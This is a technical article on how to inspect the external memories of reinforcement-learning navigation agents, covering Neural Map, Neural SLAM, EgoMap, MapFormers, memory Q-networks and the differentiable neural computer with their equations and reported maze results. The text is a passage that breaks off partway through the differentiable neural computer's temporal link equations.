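# Inspecting what navigation agents write to and read from an external memory

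## Navigation agents with a separate memory

A navigation agent is a program that moves through an environment, usually a simulated maze or building, by choosing one action at a time. Researchers mostly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and an optimiser adjusts its neural network to make the rewarded ones more probable. To act well, the agent often has to remember information from earlier in the run. It usually stores this information in the internal state of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that passes a fixed number of values from each time step to the next.

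Some navigation agents can write to and read from a table of vectors kept outside the network, called an external memory or store. The founding designs for navigation date from 2016 to 2018. Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, likened the first of these, the differentiable neural computer, to a processor with its own RAM. The Neural Map, which Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2017) described in *Neural Map*, has a table in the shape of a map. MERLIN, which Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018) described in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, adds a row to its table at every step. Because each write and read is a separate operation, an experimenter can log it. Whether the log makes the agent's memory easier to understand than an LSTM's is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one wants to understand.

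### Why a maze calls for memory

A maze with a coloured indicator is a simple task that requires memory. Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues (2016), in *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft*, built such mazes in the video game, borrowing from the T-shaped mazes used in animal experiments. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov moved the task to a flat grid. In their version, the agent starts at the top of a randomly generated maze. A tile near the start, always in the same position, is either green or blue. Two goals, one red and one teal, are further away. If the tile is green, the red goal gives a positive reward and the teal goal a negative one; if the tile is blue, the rewards are swapped. The agent sees a strip fifteen cells deep and three cells wide in front of it, and walls block the view. By the time it sees a goal, it may have passed the indicator many turns earlier.

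This is a case of partial observability. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, call a system partially observable if its observations contain only partial information about the underlying state. The probability of the next observation and reward then depends on earlier observations and actions as well as on the current observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. In the maze, a teal goal three cells ahead looks the same after a green tile as after a blue one, but the agent should walk on in one case and turn back in the other.

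The agent must keep surprisingly little information in tasks of this kind. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, prove a bound on how often it can choose correctly. Suppose there are $K$ equally likely targets, the agent's view when it decides carries no information about which one is correct, and its memory can then take $M$ distinguishable values. Each value can indicate at most one target, so the probability of a correct choice is at most $\min(1, M/K)$. With two targets, an agent without memory ($M = 1$) is right at most half the time, while one bit of memory ($M = 2$) raises the bound to 1.

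The condition about the view matters because in a wide corridor an agent could hug the left wall after green and the right wall after blue. Its position at the junction would then indicate the colour, even if the network had stored nothing. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) counts information encoded in learned action sequences among the forms of memory that need no dedicated component. If an inspector finds nothing in the store, the agent may still be encoding the information in its actions.

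The indicator maze also suits inspection because the experimenter knows beforehand which observation matters and when it starts to matter. Oh and colleagues point out that the indicator's colour does not affect how the agent should walk down the corridor and becomes relevant only when the agent faces a possible goal. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) defines the delay that memory must bridge as $t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1$, where the event begins at time $t_e$ and lasts $\Delta t$ steps, and the agent recalls it at time $t_r$. If the indicator is in view from step 2 to step 4 and the agent meets a goal at step 60, the delay is 57 steps. An agent that relies on its store should write something about the indicator around steps 2 to 4 and read it back around step 60, and the experimenter can check this against a log.

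### One running state, or a table of rows

An LSTM bridges those 57 steps with two vectors, a hidden vector $h$ and a cell vector $s$, which together make up the LSTM state. At every step the network computes new versions of both from the old ones and the current input. The central part of the calculation is

$$s_t = f_t \odot s_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(s_t),$$

where $u_t$ is a candidate for new content, the symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network also computes afresh at each step. (In this formula $o_t$ is a gate and no longer an observation; the clash of letters is standard.) The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell value survives, and the input gate $i_t$ how much of the candidate enters.

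Suppose one entry of the cell vector goes up when the agent passes a green tile. If the forget gate for that entry stays very close to 1 and the input gate very close to 0, the value lasts as long as the agent needs it. If the forget gate is 0.99, about 37 per cent of the value remains after a hundred steps. An LSTM can therefore hold the colour in a single entry, but the design does not favour this, and the colour may spread over dozens of entries that are also used for finishing a turn or backing out of a dead end. Ramani (2019), in *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*, notes that recurrent approaches do not store observations as discrete entities. One cannot pick out a part of the state as what the agent kept from step 3.

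An external memory stores the past in separate parts. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines external memory as whatever holds knowledge and experience outside the model's parameters or state, with explicit operations for reading and updating. That definition also covers text files and databases, but in the agents of 2016 to 2018 the memory is a matrix of numbers. Most of the vocabulary for it comes from *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014).

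The controller is the network, usually an LSTM, that reads from and writes to the memory. At each step in the maze, it takes in the agent's view and produces the numbers that control reading and writing, along with other outputs. A row is one vector in the memory, such as the 32 numbers the agent wrote while the green tile was in view.

To change the store, the controller produces a write weighting, which says how strongly each row changes at that step: a weighting of 1 on row 3 and 0 everywhere else would put the green tile into row 3 and leave the rest alone. In the scheme of Graves and colleagues the change has two parts, an erasure and an addition. Row $i$ becomes

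$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) \odot [1 - w_t(i)\,e_t] + w_t(i)\,a_t,$$

where $w_t(i)$ is the write weighting for that row, $e_t$ says which entries to erase and $a_t$ is the new material. A row with weighting zero comes through exactly as it was. This is the main mechanical difference from the LSTM, in which every entry passes through the gates at every step. In practice many designs compute weightings that are small without ever reaching zero, so some leakage remains. Shchendrigin and colleagues work out its size for a simpler rule in which the new content replaces the old in proportion to the weighting and the weightings sum to one. If one row receives 0.98, all the other rows together receive 0.02, and each of them moves only that small fraction of the way towards the new content.

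Reading works in a similar way. A read weighting says how much each row contributes to a read, and its entries normally sum to one; when the agent meets the teal goal it might put 0.9 on row 3, where the green tile is, and 0.1 on row 41, which it wrote in a dead end. The read vector is the weighted average that comes back,

$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\,M_t(i),$$

in this case nine parts green tile to one part dead end. The controller, or the part of the network that picks the action, then takes the read vector as an input next to the current view.

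### Why people expect the store to be easier to interpret

Each access to a store has an address (the rows that are given weight), a time (the step when it happened) and a content (the vector written or read). An experimenter can save all three at every step of a run and later look up, for example, which rows the agent read when the teal goal appeared and when it had written those rows.

An LSTM's state is as easy to record as an external memory. The LSTM that Parisotto and Salakhutdinov used for comparison had 128 units, so its hidden and cell vectors come to 256 numbers per step, or 25,600 over a run of a hundred steps. However, the recording contains the whole state at each step, without dividing it into separate items.

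The expectation that an external memory will be easier to interpret dates from the architecture's introduction in 2014, when Graves and colleagues wrote that the pattern of reads and writes "is usually easier to interpret than the internal state of an RNN" (a recurrent neural network, the class that includes LSTMs). *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models and related multimodal models, still lists better interpretability among the benefits of explicit memory.

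The 2014 sentence by Graves and colleagues applies only to feedforward controllers, which keep no state of their own between steps. An LSTM controller has a private memory, which they compared to a processor's registers, and it can mix information there across many steps. This is a serious complication for the indicator maze, because the task requires remembering only one bit, which an LSTM can easily hold. An agent could fill its store with legible rows and still take the colour from its LSTM state. Even a feedforward controller does not guarantee that the store will be easy to interpret. As the same paper observes, it can imitate a recurrent network by reading and writing one location at every step, and the store then amounts to an LSTM-like running state in a single row.

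### Four questions about a record

Whether a store is interpretable is too coarse a question to test. It breaks up into four that have separate answers and call for separate methods:

- Where was the agent when it made the record?
- When did it make the record?
- What does the record contain?
- Does the agent use it?

In a map-shaped store, each address corresponds to a place in the maze, because the agent writes only to the cell that stands for its current position. In other stores, an address such as row 41 doesn't indicate a location, so the experimenter has to match the step at which the agent wrote the row with a separate log of the agent's movements. Even then, the record may concern a different place from the one where the agent stood. If the agent can see fifteen cells ahead, a record it makes at the entrance can be about a goal at the far end of a corridor.

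If an agent writes each step's material to a new row, the row number gives the time of the record, but reusing rows makes that time harder to determine. *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) stores the time of the latest update with each row. Once all rows are full, the agent blends new content into the row that has gone longest without an update, keeping a share $1 - \lambda$ of the old content. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a row that has been blended three times still holds about a third of its original content, but its timestamp records only the last of the four writes.

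Content is the hardest of the four to read because a row is a list of unlabelled numbers. The standard tool is a decoder, or probe, which is a small model that researchers train afterwards to predict some known quantity from the agent's internal vectors. For example, they could collect the rows that an agent wrote near the start of several thousand runs, train a decoder to output "green" or "blue", and measure its accuracy on unseen runs.

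Researchers can misinterpret a memory even when they decode it correctly. A maze could have another tile, halfway along, that reverses the meaning of the indicator; Shchendrigin and colleagues study mazes with marks of this sort, which they call runes. One agent might rewrite the stored colour on crossing the tile, while another might leave the colour alone and keep the reversal elsewhere, for example in the LSTM state. The two agents would behave identically, but a decoder would correctly find "green" in the second agent's store while that agent walked to the teal goal.

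A large read weighting shows that a row went into the read vector, but the rest of the network may ignore that vector, so finding out whether the agent uses a record requires looking at its behaviour. The direct approach is to intervene on the trained agent by changing a row, a read or a write, and measure the effect. If replacing the "green" row with a "blue" one sends the agent to the other goal, the agent was relying on that row. If the agent behaves the same, either the colour reached the decision by another route or the replacement missed the part of the row that mattered.

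### Spatial and episodic records

Work on navigation often refers to spatial and episodic records, but uses both terms loosely. Here, a spatial record holds what the agent has found at a particular location, whether on one visit or several. An episodic record holds a single past event that happened at a particular step of the run. Wayne and Graves describe episodic memories simply as "event memories".

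Suppose an agent passes an open door at step 20 and finds it shut at step 90. A store of spatial records has one entry for that location, which after step 90 holds "shut", or perhaps some mixture of the two states. A store of episodic records has two entries, and the agent could in principle retrieve the earlier one to work out that the door had changed. When an agent visits each location only once, both descriptions fit the same row equally well, so a maze without revisits can't be used to distinguish them. The same problem often arises with the indicator, because "the tile by the entrance is green" and "at step 3 there was a green tile" would lead the agent to the same goal.

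Reinforcement learning researchers also use "episode" to mean a single run from start to finish. In Ramani's survey, episodic control means storing action sequences that earned a high reward so that the agent can repeat them, possibly many runs later. An episodic record in the sense above is narrower, because it is a trace of one event that the agent can retrieve within the same run.

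## Memories laid out as a map

A Neural Map agent always writes to the memory cell for its own position because Parisotto and Salakhutdinov programmed it to. A plot showing this pattern is not evidence of learning, since an untrained network with random weights would produce the same plot.

The first step in inspecting a memory is therefore to sort its behaviour into what the designer fixed, what the environment supplies while the agent runs, and what training produced. Only the last can count as a finding. In unclear cases, the experimenter can repeat the measurement on an untrained copy of the network. If the pattern appears there too, it comes from the design.

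### How Neural Map reads and writes

The Neural Map is a grid of cells, each holding one vector. In the indicator mazes, which Parisotto and Salakhutdinov call Goal-Search, the grid has 15 by 15 cells and each vector has 32 numbers, for a total of 7,200 numbers. Let $M_t(p)$ be the vector at cell $p$ at step $t$, and let $p_t$ be the cell where the agent stands. At each step, the network encodes the current view as a vector $s_t$ (a symbol used earlier for an LSTM's cell vector), then reads from the map twice and writes to it once.

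The global read passes the whole map through a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the grid as an image network slides them over pixels:

$$r_t = \mathrm{CNN}(M_t).$$

The result is a summary of the map in 32 numbers. The context read is a content lookup. The network computes a query from the current view and the summary, scores every cell by its inner product with that query, and turns the scores into a read weighting $\alpha_t$:

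$$q_t = W[s_t, r_t], \qquad \alpha_t(p) = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot M_t(p))}{\sum_{p'} \exp(q_t \cdot M_t(p'))}, \qquad c_t = \sum_p \alpha_t(p)\,M_t(p).$$

This is soft attention, so every cell gets some weight. Suppose the cell with the indicator scores 5 and the other 224 cells score 0, as they would if they held only zeros. The indicator's cell gets about 40 per cent of the weight. It would need a score of 8 to get 93 per cent. A cell that looks faint on an attention plot can therefore still be by far the best match.

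To write, a further network $f$ computes a new vector from the view, both reads and the old content of the agent's cell. The new vector replaces the old content, and every other cell stays exactly as it was:

$$n_t = f([s_t, r_t, c_t, M_t(p_t)]), \qquad M_{t+1}(p) = \begin{cases} n_t & \text{if } p = p_t \\ M_t(p) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The part of the network that picks the action receives $r_t$, $c_t$ and $n_t$, so stored information can reach the action through the global read, the context read, or the old content of the current cell, which enters $n_t$. Only the context read produces a weighting that can be logged. Even if the log shows no attention to the indicator's cell, the agent may have obtained the colour through the global read.

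Because $f$ also receives the two read vectors, the agent can copy information from one cell to another. It could read "green" at the entrance and write it again in every cell along its route.

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov also tried a gated write, which borrows its equations from the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Here the new content is a mixture of old and new:

$$n_t = (1 - z_t) \odot M_t(p_t) + z_t \odot \hat{n}_t, \qquad \hat{n}_t = \tanh\big(W_h[s_t, r_t, c_t] + U_h(\rho_t \odot M_t(p_t))\big).$$

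The network computes both gates, $z_t$ and $\rho_t$, from the view, the reads and the old content. An entry of $z_t$ near 0 keeps the old value, while an entry near 1 replaces it with the candidate $\hat{n}_t$. The gate $\rho_t$ controls how much of the old content goes into the candidate. With this version, an inspector can also log the values of $z_t$ on a second visit to a cell, which show how much of the first record the agent kept. *Semantic MapNet* (2020) later used the same kind of write to map buildings, with 256 numbers for every two-centimetre square of floor. It updates each cell independently, so new observations don't change the records of areas seen earlier.

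In another variant, each cell's vector has two halves, a key that the network compares with the query and a value that the read returns. Separating the numbers used to find a record from the numbers returned would make the content easier to decode.

The agent gets its position from the environment, and Parisotto and Salakhutdinov call the need for such an "oracle" a major disadvantage. Training determines only what the cells contain and how the agent reads them. A decoder that recovers the agent's path from the order in which cells changed would only recover the coordinates that the environment had supplied.

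### A map that moves with the agent

The egocentric version needs only the agent's displacement. The agent stays at the centre of the map and always writes there, while the stored vectors shift the opposite way to its movement. If the agent moves by $(u, v)$ cells, the shifted map is

$$\bar{M}_t(a, b) = M_t(a + u,\; b + v),$$

with zeros wherever the right-hand side falls outside the grid. (The published formula has minus signs, which amounts to measuring the velocity in the opposite direction.) The two reads and the write then work as before on $\bar{M}_t$. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov argue that velocity is usually easier to obtain than absolute position in a real environment.

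Because the map shifts as the agent moves, a cell no longer stands for a fixed place. The inspector has to add up the logged displacements and undo them to draw the records on a floor plan. The map also loses whatever moves past its edge. A 15 by 15 grid extends seven cells from the agent in each direction, so a record from the entrance disappears once the agent is eight rows further down, unless the agent has already copied the content to a nearer cell.

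### Performance in the mazes

Parisotto and Salakhutdinov trained each Goal-Search agent for 160 million steps on random mazes and tested it on 1,000 held-out mazes. They compared the Neural Map with an LSTM and a memory network, which attends over the last 32 observations but doesn't choose what to store. An agent that moved at random solved 38.8 per cent of the test mazes.

| Agent | Small mazes (2017) | Large mazes (2017) | All mazes (2017) | All mazes (2018 version) |
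|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 65.5% | 47.5% | 57.4% | 91.4% |
| Memory network, 32 steps | 92.6% | 69.7% | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| Neural Map | 93.5% | 87.9% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Neural Map, gated write | 97.7% | 94.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The last column comes from the version that Parisotto and Salakhutdinov presented at ICLR in 2018. The Neural Map figures are unchanged, but the LSTM's is 34 points higher, which cuts the gated map's lead from 39 points to 5. Most of the 2017 gap evidently came from a weak baseline. The gated map still has an advantage in the large mazes, where it solved 94.0 per cent and the 2018 LSTM solved 83.4.

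Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2018) found that an agent with a gated map of only 8 by 8 cells solved 97.3 per cent of mazes, slightly more than with the full-sized map, even though several maze positions shared a cell. Agents with egocentric maps solved between 82.7 and 95.5 per cent, depending on whether they also received their position as input.

These scores don't show where the agent kept the colour, but the network design does for the basic Goal-Search agent. That agent has no recurrent state, so apart from its position and heading, only the map carries information from one step to the next. If it reliably picks the right goal, it must have recorded the colour in the map.

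### The second memory in Doom

This argument does not hold for the agents that Parisotto and Salakhutdinov trained in 3D mazes built with the video game Doom. A red or green torch was visible at the start, and the agent had to find the tower of the same colour within 420 steps. The memory was a grid of 9 by 9 cells, and the program assigned the agent to a cell by rounding the coordinates that the game supplied.

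Many positions in the maze therefore fell into one cell. An agent with only a Neural Map tended to get stuck facing a wall. It would start to turn left, forget which way it had been turning and turn right, sometimes repeating this until time ran out. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov added an LSTM just before the output, which kept track of recent actions and let the agent complete its turns. They report no results for the map alone.

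All agents trained in a single maze and were then tested in six others. The combined agent found the right tower in 66.6 per cent of test episodes, compared with 60.3 per cent for a memory network limited to 16 steps and 52.4 per cent for an LSTM. These figures are for the best network of each kind, chosen by its score in the training maze. Each figure covers a thousand episodes, so chance differences between episodes are too small to explain the 14-point gap between the combined agent and the LSTM, but differences between training runs could account for part of it.

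The drawback was that the LSTM added a second memory, so the torch's colour might now be stored in the map, in the LSTM state or in both. In the 2018 version, an LSTM also produces the query for the context read, so it helps decide what the agent looks up.

The scores in the later Doom results don't show which memory supplied the colour in any particular episode. In the smallest mazes, an LSTM alone reached the right tower in 95.7 per cent of episodes, and the two agents that combined it with a Neural Map did so in 95.8 and 94.6 per cent, so the LSTM could evidently retain the colour by itself over short delays. In the largest mazes, the LSTM alone fell to 60.3 per cent while the combined agents stayed above 70, so the map probably contributed more there.

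### Robot mapping inside the memory access

Roboticists had long worked on estimating a robot's position, which Neural Map gets from an oracle. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot builds a map while estimating its own position on it. *Neural SLAM* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2017) built the steps of this procedure into the way a network addresses a grid-shaped memory.

Their agent starts from a known position, and each head, one for writing and one for reading, begins with a weighting spread over the area its sensor can cover. At every step the program treats the previous weighting as a belief about where the agent is. It takes the weighting's centre of mass as the position, estimates the heading from where the weight lies, and moves the weighting according to the last action. The controller, an LSTM, also issues a key for a content lookup. A learned gate $g_t$, between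 0 and 1, then mixes the lookup $w^c_t$ with the moved weighting $\bar{w}_t$:

$$w^g_t = g_t\,w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\,\bar{w}_t.$$

Next the network spreads the result over neighbouring cells to allow for errors in motion and sensing. It then sharpens the result by raising each weight to a power of at least 1 and rescaling. With a power of 2, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31. The learned gate is useful to an inspector because a value near 0 means that the head moves according to the programmed motion model, and a value near 1 means that it selects cells by their content.

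In the trained agent, Zhang and colleagues saw the write weighting concentrate around the agent's position while the read weighting spread over the whole world. The write pattern is weak evidence of learning, because the known start and the motion model already keep a weighting near the agent. The read pattern is better evidence, because both heads have the same addressing rules and starting weighting, so the difference between them must come from training.

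The contents of the memory are harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues chose to interpret a stored number $m$ as evidence that a cell is occupied, with probability $1 - 1/(1 + e^{m})$, so an initial zero means even odds. But the agent was trained on rewards for exploring, which do not require a stored number to represent a wall.

The Neural SLAM agent had to see every reachable cell of an unknown world. After training on worlds of up to 12 by 12 cells, it finished 46 of 50 worlds of 16 by 16 cells within the 750-step limit. An agent with two stacked LSTMs and no external memory finished 5. The controller's state still goes directly to the action output alongside the read vector, so Neural SLAM also has two memories.

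Zhang and colleagues criticised Neural Map for relying on a known position. They also wrote that it makes no use of its two-dimensional layout, because all its operations would work on a plain list of rows. That is true of the context read and the write, but the global read's filters cover neighbouring cells, so shuffling the grid would change their results.

### From the agent's place to the object's place

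Neural Map writes each observation to the cell where the agent is standing. An object seen from two directions therefore ends up in two cells, as Beeching, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020) point out in *EgoMap*. EgoMap instead uses the camera's geometry and a depth reading to put each visual feature in the cell where the object is. An attention plot for such a map shows which object the agent is looking up, while one for Neural Map shows where the agent was when it recorded something.

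Neural Map receives information about movement that an ordinary LSTM lacks, so Beeching and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison than the original, in which their recurrent baseline received the same information. They trained every agent three times in Doom mazes. Neural Map scored slightly below the baseline when collecting four or six items in order (2.22 against 2.27, and 2.47 against 2.55) and was nearly level with it in a search for the exit. It was clearly ahead only at finding a totem and returning to the starting point, with 0.72 against 0.63. EgoMap scored 0.85 on that task and had the highest test score on the other three. It received exact movements from the simulator, but when the experimenters added noise, it still outscored the baseline up to an error of about 10 per cent.

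### Learning position instead of receiving it

*MapNet* (2018) was an early alternative to the oracle. It compares the current input with its whole map and takes the best match as the agent's position. It still needed labels for training, since it learned from recorded trajectories with known positions and headings. Beeching and colleagues note that it did not control an agent. *Multigrid Neural Memory* (2019) used a grid of convolutional recurrent units to learn to localise from local observations.

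Models from 2025 go further with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. In *MapFormers*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) trained transformers on walks across a grid. Transformers are networks that attend over the vectors of all earlier steps. The input alternates between actions and observations without marking which is which, and the model must predict the next observation. Because the objects are placed at random, the model can predict with certainty only when the walk returns to a cell already visited.

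For each input the model computes a small movement vector $\Delta_k$, sums these vectors over time, and converts the sum into angles that represent position:

$$\theta_t = \omega \odot W_{\text{out}} \sum_{k \le t} \Delta_k.$$

If the movement vectors for opposite steps cancel, a walk one step east, north, west and south sums to zero, and the model can recognise the starting cell. Rambaud and colleagues found that, after training, opposite actions had opposite movement vectors and observations had vectors near zero. On grids twice as wide and much emptier than in training, the models with two movement dimensions were right on 99 to 100 per cent of revisits, while no baseline transformer passed 70 per cent.

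The designers still choose the summation and the number of dimensions. A model restricted to one movement dimension reached only 66 per cent on two-dimensional grids of the training size. MapFormers keep their records in order of time and attach the learned position to each, so they have no cells that stand for places. An inspector would have to decode the position instead of reading it off an address. These models also do not choose their own route, so they do not show whether an agent trained by reward would learn the same code.

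Even when a network computes its own position, its training targets may contain that position. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes an LSTM that receives no direct supervision on its position. It learns by predicting the activity of artificial place cells at the end of a path, and that activity encodes the true position. The LSTM develops its position code through training, but the experimenter in effect chose what it would represent. *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation of cognitive maps* (2025) similarly trains a predictive model to align its internal state with the trajectory that a path-integration module produces.

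Navigation agents from 2026 still build their maps from known geometry. *What Should a Navigator Remember?* (2026) marks each map cell as free, occupied or unknown, using depth images and their camera poses. *Allocentric Memory, Egocentric Acting* (2026), which covers aerial navigation, ties each of 196 map cells to a fixed physical location and computes its coordinates by formula. A record's location is therefore easy to read, for the same reason as in Neural Map.

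The recent model most similar to the egocentric Neural Map is a world model, a network that predicts future views from past views and actions. In *Flow Equivariant World Models*, Lillemark, Huang and colleagues (2026) shift a learned map according to the known action at each step. They describe one variant of Neural Map as a special case of their design. They also add several copies of the map that drift at different velocities, so that a moving object keeps moving in the map while it is out of view.

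The experiments separate the contributions of design and training unusually well. In a flat world of drifting digits, the full model's mean squared error over 20 predicted frames was 0.0005. Without the shift for the agent's own movement, the error rose to 0.1234. A version with neither the shift nor the drifting copies, which received the action as an ordinary input, had an error of 0.1125, so it did not learn an adequate substitute.

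In a three-dimensional room, by contrast, the network has to learn how to turn a first-person view into entries on a map seen from above. Lillemark and colleagues tested this by training a decoder to locate coloured blocks from the model's internal state, then measuring how far the decoded positions departed from the blocks' true movement between steps. The error fell from 6.96 before training to 0.22 afterwards. The untrained model had the same programmed shift, so the improvement came from what the model learned.

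| Memory | Fixed by the designer | Supplied from outside | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Map, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov | Write only at the agent's cell; leave other cells unchanged | Agent's position | Cell contents, queries, filters of the global read, write gate |
| Egocentric version, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov | Write at the centre; shift the map with each move | Agent's displacement | As for Neural Map |
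| Neural SLAM, Zhang and colleagues | Motion model; order of the addressing steps | Starting position, sensor range, last action | Contents, keys, gate, spreading, sharpening |
| EgoMap, Beeching and colleagues | Projection of features to the object's place | Movement, depth, camera geometry | Visual features, queries, filters of the global read |
| MapFormers, Rambaud and colleagues | Summation of movements; number of dimensions | Unlabelled actions and observations | Which inputs are movements, and their direction and size |
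| Flow-equivariant map, Lillemark and colleagues | Shift with each action; region of the map in view | Known actions | Contents; conversion of views into map entries |

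## Memories addressed by content or by order

In a store with no spatial layout, the agent can find a row only by its content or by the order in which it was written. The audit used for the maps also applies here.

### A store of recent frames

The simplest store of this kind belongs to the memory Q-network, one of the agents that Oh and colleagues trained in their Minecraft mazes. A Q-network estimates, for each available action, how much reward the agent will go on to collect. The memory version bases its estimates on the current frame and a read from the last $M$ frames. An image network turns each frame into a vector $e$, and two learned matrices turn that vector into a key and a value:

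$$k_i = W^{\text{key}} e_{t-i}, \qquad v_i = W^{\text{val}} e_{t-i}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, M.$$

The network also computes a query $h_t = W^c e_t$ from the current frame, compares it with every key and averages the values:

$$p_t(i) = \frac{\exp(h_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(h_t \cdot k_j)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_i p_t(i)\, v_i.$$

The program stores every frame and drops it $M$ steps later, so there is nothing to learn from a log of the writes. Training determines how the network encodes frames and which ones it looks up.

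Row $i$ always holds the frame from $i$ steps ago, so the time of each record is exact, but a given frame moves down one row at every step. If an inspector plots attention against row number, steady attention to one frame appears to drift, so the plot should use the frame's time step, $t - i$, instead. The memory holds only the most recent frames. In the corridor task, Oh and colleagues stored 11 frames during training and 49 when testing on longer corridors. Once the indicator's frame is older than the oldest stored frame, the agent can't read it.

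They also built two variants with an LSTM. In the recurrent version, the LSTM produces the query. In the feedback version, the LSTM also receives the previous read vector, so one read can affect the next. Only the plain network has no recurrent state, so it must get the indicator's colour from the stored frames.

The published attention pictures all show the feedback version. In a long corridor, the agent looks at the indicator and then walks to the far end. Its attention focuses sharply on the indicator's frame only when it has to choose a goal. In a second task, the agent sees two rooms and must go to one goal if their colour patterns match and to another if they differ. Its attention moves gradually from one room's frames to the other's as it nears the goals. In a random maze where it must visit two goals in the right order, it attends to the indicator and the first goal.

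These pictures show individual runs, and the agent in them has an LSTM that could also have stored the colour. Oh and colleagues report that the plain and recurrent versions behaved similarly but attended to the indicator less sharply, which they say led to more wrong choices in large mazes. Their success rates support this only in part. After training on corridors of 5, 7 and 9 blocks, the plain network reached the right goal in 97.9 per cent of episodes in corridors of 30 blocks, and the feedback version in 98.1 per cent. A clear gap appeared only at 40 blocks, where the plain network succeeded in 77.2 per cent of episodes and the feedback version in 89.0 per cent. At that length, the frame containing the indicator may have been close to leaving the window.

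The room-matching task shows more clearly that attention plots can mislead. The plain network attended to both rooms before choosing, as a correct strategy would, but it was right 99.0 per cent of the time on the training patterns and only 69.3 per cent on new ones. Oh and colleagues note that the read vector is a weighted average of the two patterns, which makes them hard to compare, and they think the network memorised the averages it met in training. The feedback version, which can read one room and then the other, scored 91.8 per cent on new patterns.

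### How the differentiable neural computer writes

The differentiable neural computer (DNC) has to choose where to write as well as where to read. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, gave it one write head and several read heads. All of them can use the same content lookup. For a key $k$ and a number $\beta$ called the key strength, row $i$ receives the weight

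$$C(M, k, \beta)(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, D(k, M(i)))}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, D(k, M(j)))}, \qquad D(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}.$$

$D$ is the cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The controller sets $\beta$ at each step, with a minimum of 1, and a larger value makes the lookup more selective. Pérez-Ortiz (2017), in *A bit-by-bit guide to the equations governing differentiable neural computers*, gives an example with two rows whose similarities to the key are 0.81 and 0.99. They get 45 and 55 per cent of the weight when $\beta$ is 1, and 14 and 86 per cent when it is 10.

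To find free rows, the program keeps a usage value between 0 and 1 for each row. Writing to a row raises its usage. After a read, the controller can lower the usage again through a free gate $f^i_t$, one for each read head:

$$\psi_t = \prod_i \big(1 - f^i_t\, w^{r,i}_{t-1}\big), \qquad u_t = \big(u_{t-1} + w^w_{t-1} - u_{t-1} \odot w^w_{t-1}\big) \odot \psi_t.$$

Here $w^{r,i}$ is the read weighting of head $i$ and $w^w$ is the write weighting. If a head read row 3 with full weight and its free gate is 1, the usage of row 3 falls to zero.

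The program then sorts the rows from least to most used. If $\phi_j$ is the row in position $j$ of that list, its allocation weight is

$$a_t(\phi_j) = \big(1 - u_t(\phi_j)\big) \prod_{i<j} u_t(\phi_i).$$

In another example from Pérez-Ortiz, four rows with usages of 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 get allocation weights of 0.12, 0.016, 0.8 and 0.04, so most of the new material goes to the third row. If a row has a usage of zero, it gets all the weight. If every row has a usage of 1, the allocation weights are all zero, and the agent can write only to rows it finds by content.

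Two further gates combine these options into the write weighting:

$$w^w_t = g^w_t \big[\, g^a_t\, a_t + (1 - g^a_t)\, c^w_t \,\big],$$

where $c^w_t$ is a content lookup with a separate write key. The write gate $g^w_t$ sets how much the agent writes at all. The allocation gate $g^a_t$ decides between a free row and an existing one. In a maze with an indicator and a rune that reverses its meaning, an agent might open both gates at the indicator, which puts the colour in a fresh row. At the rune it might close the allocation gate and use a key that resembles the stored colour, so that it revises the same row.

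The row then changes by the erase-and-add rule of the neural Turing machine. Because the erase vector acts on each entry separately, the result can be hard to recognise. In an example from Pérez-Ortiz, a row contains 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, and the values −1.5, −1.3 and −1.1 are written to it with a weight of 0.8 and erase values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The row becomes −1.16, −0.68 and 0.32. The last entry is the old value plus 0.8 times the new one, and is not close to either.

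Much of the pattern in a plot of the writes would come from the program itself. In a freshly initialised network both gates sit near 0.5, so while unused rows remain, about a quarter of each write goes to the least-used row. Successive writes filling successive rows are therefore weak evidence of learning, and the timing of the gates' opening and closing is much better evidence.

### How it reads in order

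Content lookup can't answer the question "what came next?" unless the rows themselves contain the answer. The DNC therefore records the order of its writes in a temporal link matrix $L_t$, whose entry $L_t(i, j)$ is close to 1 if row $i$ was the next row written after row $j$. To build this matrix, the program first tracks which row it wrote last, in a vector $p_t$:

$$p_t = \Big(1 - \sum_i w^w_t(i)\Big)\, p_{t-1} + w^w_t,$$

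$$L_t(i, j) = \big(1 - w^w_t(i) - w^w_t(j)\big)\, L_{t-1}(i, j) + w^w_t(i)\, p_{t-1}(j).$$

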